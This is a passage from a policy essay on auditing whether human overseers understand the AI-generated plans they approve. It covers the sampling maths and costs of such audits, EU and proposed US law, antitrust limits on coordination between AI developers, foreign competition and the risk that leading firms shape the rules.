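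After a failure, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on the work, including versions that only its own staff use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. An appeal doesn't lift the halt. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw releases it has already made. Individuals aren't supposed to suffer for a bad result, since people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know. An executive is responsible for the fix.

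An organisation that wants to use these audits for teach-then-approve would need to make one change, which is to question the approver separately from colleagues. The audits pass a team if any member knows the answer. The engineers behind the Boeing 737 MAX might well have passed such an audit of MCAS, because somebody at Boeing knew each of the facts that the chief project engineer lacked when he approved it.

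### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share *f* of a company's work would fail an audit. If the auditors choose pieces of work at random, each has a chance 1 − f of passing, and the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Rearranging this gives the number of audits needed for a chosen P:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

With f = 25% and P = 99%, the formula gives 4.605/0.288, or 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so the company needs 17, as Bodkin and colleagues report. The formula also reproduces their other figures.

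| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers are right only if an audit never passes a team that should fail. If auditors notice only 70% of real failures, *f* drops from 25% to 17.5%, and the company needs 24 audits instead of 17. The numbers also depend on failures being mostly unrelated to each other. If all the failures are in one department, a random sample could easily miss it, so it is worth auditing every department at least occasionally.

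Auditors can also look where trouble seems likely. Bodkin and colleagues suggest watching how long people spend inspecting what AI agents produce, how precisely they specify the work, and whether the documentation is accurate. Targeted audits should find failures sooner, but a company can't use them to estimate how common failures are, so it also needs some random audits to know whether it is getting better or worse.

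### What the audits would cost

At the 45 auditor hours per audit given earlier, 17 audits a quarter would take about 770 hours. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the 22 audits in their trial to take 150 hours of company staff time. At that rate, 17 audits would take about 120 staff hours, bringing the total to about 890 hours a quarter.

In the hospital example, each overseer spent two hours on cases and one hour on the test. A panel of three therefore spends nine person-hours per plan on both, including three on the test.

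| New-concept plans per quarter | Hours to teach and test on every plan | Hours for the tests alone | Hours for 17 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 234 | 78 | 890 |
| 300 | 2,700 | 900 | 890 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 890 |

At 1,000 plans a quarter, the audits take about a tenth as long as teaching and testing overseers on every plan. But this comparison overstates the savings, because audits only check whether overseers have learned the concepts, and they still have to be taught. Compared with testing alone, audits save time only above about 300 plans a quarter. A panel that handles two plans a week should test its overseers on every plan.

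The comparison changes if the company's own people are the bottleneck. They spend only 120 hours on the audits, and they would spend more than that on tests if there were more than about 40 plans. The company can hire more auditors more easily than it can find a second medical director, although people who can examine frontier AI research are also scarce.

### The plan that nobody audits

Random audits can reveal that overseers often approve plans they don't understand, but they are likely to miss a single disastrous plan. If a company approves 1,000 plans in a quarter and nobody understands the one that matters most, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it. Auditors who are good at judging risk might be ten times as likely to choose that plan, but they would still miss it about five times out of six. Random selection would have to cover 900 plans to have a 90% chance of including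 it.

Audits can also come too late. An audit done after the work is finished can still stop an AI model before it is released, but it is much less useful for a plan that does its damage when somebody carries it out, such as the hospital's. Overseers should still learn and take the test before approving any plan with severe, irreversible consequences. Audits are better suited to checking the many plans that the organisation treats as routine or familiar.

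Audits might also change how people behave when nobody is auditing them. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But the penalty needed to deter skipping is large. With a 1.7% chance of an audit, it has to be about 59 times what people save by skipping the lesson. If a panel saves nine hours, the penalty must be worth more than about 530 hours. A halted release is probably a bigger loss than that for a company, but the overseers who skipped the lesson bear almost none of it because individuals aren't punished. A lot therefore depends on the executive who has to fix the problem.

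### Whether the audits would survive a race

Bodkin and colleagues expect companies to be tempted to weaken the audits to stay ahead. They argue that independent auditors and published results would make this harder, and that leaders of AI companies have their own reasons to keep track of what they are building. They think the strongest protection would be an outside mandate that holds competing laboratories to the same standards.

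Two firms that compete repeatedly have a reason to keep teaching their overseers only if each can see whether the other does, and publishing audit grades would let them see it. The argument from leaders' own interests is weaker, because Boeing's leaders also had good reason to want to know how their plane could fail, and that was not enough.

Independence is also hard to achieve while audits are voluntary. There are only a few frontier developers, so an auditor who offends one may lose a large share of their work, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may therefore be reluctant to report failures. The pressure would be greatest just before a release. An auditor who doesn't want to halt the release can award a conditional pass, so whoever supervises the auditors should check whether conditional passes become more common near deadlines.

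Some of the outside oversight this requirement needs is already being set up for other reasons. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI has made a similar commitment. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to let evaluators test what its staff understand, but evaluators who already know the code and the people could add such a test with much less work than starting from nothing.

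The audits have not been tried yet. The proposed trial would use at least two full-time auditors for about three months, and a failure wouldn't stop any release. One target is for two auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings, which would be high for an untested marking scheme. If nearly everybody passes, the trial can't show whether the staff understand their work or the auditors are easy to satisfy. The trial could test this by including, without telling the auditors, a few teams who have briefly studied a contribution but had no part in it, since the audit is too easy if they pass too.

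### What the law asks of overseers

A law can change a firm's incentives even if its rivals remain just as aggressive. In the earlier example of two firms competing for a contract worth 100, a firm that skips teaching still comes out 20 ahead after an expected loss of 10 from skipping. An expected fine of more than 20 would make teaching the better choice for both firms. If inspectors catch one in four firms that skip, the fine has to be above 80, most of the contract's value.

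The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring understanding. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, watch for problems, resist relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices.

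The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Anyone designing a rule to comply with the Act should check the dates in the current text.

Teach-then-approve requires overseers to understand the plan, but Article 14 is about understanding the system. The medical director could know exactly how often her system's forecasts are wrong, and how to switch it off, without having heard of collateral sensitivity. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that the Act is vague about how much an overseer has to understand, and Article 14 doesn't require overseers to be tested. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market,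 so it wouldn't cover much of the work that comprehension audits are for.

Laws in other fields require tests of understanding. In the United States, people must pass a licensing examination before they can operate a nuclear reactor's controls. Those examiners can write next year's questions now because the physics of reactors is settled. But an examiner of AI plans would need new questions whenever a plan used a new concept.

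### Approval before release

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' account, which mentions no test of overseers' understanding in any of the bills.

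| Bill | Who evaluates models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September he had argued for a law requiring every AI company to have independent monitors inside it (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill would amount to a licensing system. That solves part of the competitive problem, because a developer gains less by rushing its own review if its rivals also need approval to release a model.

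But approving a model is different from approving its plans. Once an antibiotic-planning system has its licence, it can propose thousands of plans, and the licence won't help the director understand any of them. Officials can also approve something they don't understand, as the US aviation regulator did when it let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

Licensing also needs a lot of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that such a requirement is effective only if the government's testing centre can keep up with every frontier release. It counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If all five released models as fast as Google did in autumn 2026, four in seven weeks, officials would have to judge about 150 models a year, more than three times the number of novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025. Developers would presumably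 release fewer, larger updates if each needed approval, but the regulator would still need many more experts than such an agency usually starts with.

The easiest basis for a teaching rule would be the clause in the SAFE AI Act that would let the testing centre require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Officials could define this to mean that the person who approves an AI-run experiment must have passed a test on the ideas behind it. They could also define it as just a signature, so the rules they write under the clause matter more than the clause itself.

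The bill would add civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could set stricter rules. But most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. In that time, a flow of plans that doubles every ten months would grow to three and a half times its size, and one that doubles every four months would grow to almost 23 times its size. A company that waits for the law to take effect before training its overseers will start with a much bigger backlog.

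The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the first version required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Auditors could ask what people understand, but those requirements don't oblige them to.

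Liability works without anyone having to inspect the lessons. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people, so firms would bear more of the harm they cause. Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law shouldn't excuse them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but doubts it is enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. A firm can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the firm is worth.

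Courts could encourage teaching by treating approval of a plan the overseer doesn't understand as a lack of reasonable care. Overseers' test scores would then be useful evidence in a lawsuit. Companies might respond by teaching properly, or by collecting certificates from very easy tests, so courts would need to look at the questions as well as the scores.

### Agreements between developers

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would probably be good if the world could slow AI development to gain time. It set demanding conditions, which Goldstein (2026) examines in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other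 developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The main danger is cheating, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Countries have verified compliance with arms-control treaties, but building the means and the trust to do so took decades, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

An agreement to teach overseers would require much less than a pause, since each company could keep training. But it would be harder to verify, because a large training run uses a lot of chips and electricity, while a lesson leaves almost no trace outside the company. The developers could use a shared team of auditors, who would tell every member each company's grades but nothing about its plans. A company that stopped complying would then have trouble hiding it.

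In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He noted that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

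US antitrust law treats some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint pause is the hardest case, according to an article in Lawfare, because companies would be agreeing to hold back their most valuable products. A common standard for testing overseers looks easier to defend, since it doesn't set prices or release dates. But it would still delay products, and a lawyer for a dissatisfied customer could cite that delay.

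Fear of a lawsuit can keep AI laboratories from cooperating in ways a court might have allowed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working with competitors would attract regulators' attention, and quotes a request from Anthropic for guidance on what the law permits. An earlier Lawfare article suggests that Congress could protect safety cooperation as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Regulators could also announce, without a new law, that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

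Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' appeal for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Companies that meet to discuss teaching overseers could end up discussing when to release products. If the government set the standard instead, each company could comply without agreeing on anything with its rivals, and customers would at least have had a say in the standard through their representatives.

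### Rivals that no rule reaches

Even a strict American law wouldn't bind a developer in China. Goldstein notes that the word "China" doesn't appear in Anthropic's discussion of how to manage self-improving AI, although he thinks a global pause can't be achieved without Beijing. He thinks the United States appears to be ahead mainly because its companies have more computing power, an advantage that China is determined to remove.

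The size of the lead limits how much delay the leaders can absorb. Suppose that developers bound by a teaching rule are 26 weeks ahead of a rival who isn't, and that both would otherwise progress at the same speed. If the rule holds up all work for two weeks at each of six approvals a year, the leaders lose 12 weeks of progress a year. Their lead lasts

26 / 12 ≈ 2.2 years

This gets worse as AI speeds up the rest of the work. If both sides become twice as fast but lessons take as long as before, the 40 weeks of other work take 20. The full cycle of six approvals then takes 32 weeks, with more than a third of that time spent on teaching, and the lead runs out in about eight months.

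As with product releases, the delays don't accumulate if the leaders can start the next project while overseers learn about the last one. The leaders would keep about 24 weeks of their 26-week lead. Competition from the foreign rival is therefore a much stronger argument against a rule that halts all research than against one that holds back particular plans.

Governments can also lengthen the lead. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on exports of advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei also argues that there are other ways to slow China down and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. That is easier to believe if the rule causes a two-week delay than if it causes a two-year one. The hotline that the United States and China have set up for reporting AI incidents is a start, but neither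 country could use it to check whether the other's overseers understood what they approved.

Some rules apply across borders. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell their systems in Europe, so a Chinese developer has to follow it to reach customers there. The Act doesn't cover the developer's work for its own government at home.

### Whether binding rules protect the leaders

Critics suspect that leading companies want regulation because it will hurt their smaller competitors more. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug maker could get through it. It describes restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download, as part of the same strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but doesn't think the industry should write it, and notes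 that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race and preparing to go public.

The critics have a point. If 17 audits a quarter take 890 hours, they use about 0.04% of the working time of a company with 5,000 employees, but about 9% at a company of 20. Similarly, a rule requiring a trained microbiologist to check every overseer's lesson would suit a large teaching hospital better than a small clinic.

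Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, according to his statement in The Code. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks it is too simple to see all regulation as either helping big companies or restraining them, because so much depends on what the rule requires.

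An exemption like that answers most of the objection, but a small company can use a powerful model to run a water system, and its overseers can be as ignorant as anyone's. Exempting low-stakes plans from the teaching requirement would make more sense than exempting low-revenue companies. Shared auditors and lessons would also help small firms, since a good lesson on collateral sensitivity works in any hospital.

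Leading companies might also use their influence to make rules too weak. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the bill might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A teaching rule written by the companies it covers could be similarly weak, requiring only a short lesson and an easy test, and giving the companies a certificate that protects them in court.

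The other serious objection is that delay harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the hospital's plan would prevent ten infections a month, a nine-day wait for the director's lesson and the laboratory's results means about three more patients get infected. Supporters of a rule have to count those patients, just as they count the patients who would suffer if the plan bred bacteria resistant to both drugs. The rule is easier to defend if it applies only where resistance would be likely to harm more patients than the delay, and if the hospital tests its bacteria while the director is still learning.
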